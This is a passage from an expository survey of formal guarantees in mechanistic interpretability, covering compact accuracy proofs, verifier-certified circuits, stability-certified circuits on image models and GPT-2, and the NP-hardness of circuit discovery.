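The proved accuracy falls because the proof assigns each unexplained part its most damaging value, whereas optimal ablation uses the least damaging constant. Suppose one path through a network contributes y to the output and another contributes −y, where y is −1 or +1. The total is always 0. Bounding the paths separately proves only that the total is at least −2, because this allows y to be −1 in one path and +1 in the other. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the part that two terms share into one of them before bounding each. Without this step, the last proof in the table would have guaranteed only 34.9%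 accuracy.

Such losses accumulate over the steps of a computation. When the researchers approximated each matrix in a product separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the resulting proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable explanation for why small errors in a network don't add up. If so, the method will be hard to extend to large language models.

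Running a model on every input can prove its accuracy without any explanation of how it works, so a proof of accuracy isn't automatically evidence for an explanation. A short proof with a good bound is better evidence, because it works only if its simplifications are roughly true of the model. Gross and colleagues found that proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for models that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess explanations that researchers have found by other methods.

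### Circuits with certificates

Proofs can cover edits as well as inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove that a circuit's outputs stay within a chosen tolerance of the full network's for every image within a small distance of some given images. They feed the circuit and the network the same input and use a program called a verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. Roughly, a verifier passes ranges through the layers instead of single values. For example, if x is between 1 and 2.5, then ReLU(x − 2) is between 0 and 0.5.

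They also prove a guarantee for patching, where the circuit's input is fixed and everything outside the circuit can take the values it would have on any image in a chosen region. One proof therefore covers infinitely many patches, which sampling cannot do.

Verified search is slow even for small image networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, an ordinary search took 0.23 seconds per circuit, but only 46.5% of the circuits matched the network throughout the region. A search that verified every step took about 50 minutes and found slightly larger circuits, averaging 19 filters instead of 16. On three other datasets, between 9.5% and 27.6% of the ordinary circuits passed. Under the patching test, 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed, and the verified searches took between 3 and 90 minutes. The guarantees hold only around particular images, and Hadad and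 colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

Even a guarantee that a circuit matches the network on every input doesn't make the circuit unique. In one example, a network takes the XOR of six components, which compute x₂, x₁, x₁, "x₁ XOR x₂", "x₁ XOR x₂" and 0. The whole network outputs x₂. So does the first component on its own, and so do the second and fourth together. Both circuits match the network on every input and neither contains a smaller circuit that does, yet they have no components in common.

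In the same network, a search that removes components one at a time can stop too early. The first three components together also output x₂, and removing any one of them changes the output, but removing the second and third together doesn't. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen under certain conditions. The main condition is that the states produced by inputs in the patching region are closed under patching, which is probably rare in trained networks.

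Where the conditions hold, interventions also give a lower bound on the size of a circuit. Suppose patching component 3 breaks the behaviour, and so does patching components 1 and 2 together. Any working circuit must then include component 3 and at least one of the other two, so it has at least two components.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, reached larger models by certifying something else, namely that a circuit would stay the same if someone slightly changed the examples used to find it. They delete each example with probability p, search for a circuit using the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep the components that the search reliably selects in more than a share τ of the runs. With 99.9% confidence, the certified decisions then survive any r additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

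r = ln(1.5 − τ)/ln(p), rounded down

In the main image experiments, τ was 0.95 and p was 0.6. This gives 1.17, so the certificate covers a change to one example. Covering five changes with the same τ would require deleting about 89% of the examples in every run, which is practical only with a large dataset.

Anani and colleagues applied the procedure to standard image models and GPT-2 small. It took about 2.4 times as long as a single search. On GPT-2's name task, the certified circuit contained 12.9% of the model's connections, compared with 30% for an ordinary circuit. Both circuits had 100% accuracy.

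A stable circuit can still be wrong, because a search that always finds the same misleading circuit also qualifies for a certificate. The accuracy figures for images don't show that the circuits are correct. Certified circuits for ResNet-101 averaged 95% on ImageNet photographs, while the full model scored 78%, so the circuits can't be reproducing the model's behaviour exactly. Each circuit's test also used only pictures of its own class, so a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would have scored 100% on the crocodile test.

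### The difficulty of finding a good circuit

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analyse how the work of finding a circuit grows with the size of the network. One version of the problem asks for a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the network's output on a single input. They prove that many versions are NP-hard, so unless P equals NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size. Restricting the search to shallow networks doesn't remove the difficulty, and for many versions they also rule out efficient approximations.

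These results concern the worst case, so the networks that training produces may be easier to analyse. Researchers can still find useful circuits by trial and error, but the results rule out an efficient method that finds the smallest circuit in every network. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can find certain hidden behaviours from the weights.

A weaker guarantee is easy to obtain. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit quasi-minimal if it reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one component whose removal would break it. If components are removed one after another, in any order, some removal must break the behaviour, because the full network produces it and an empty one doesn't. A binary search finds such a point in about ten checks for a network with 1,000 components. The circuit left just before that removal contains one component shown to be necessary,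 but the others may be superfluous.
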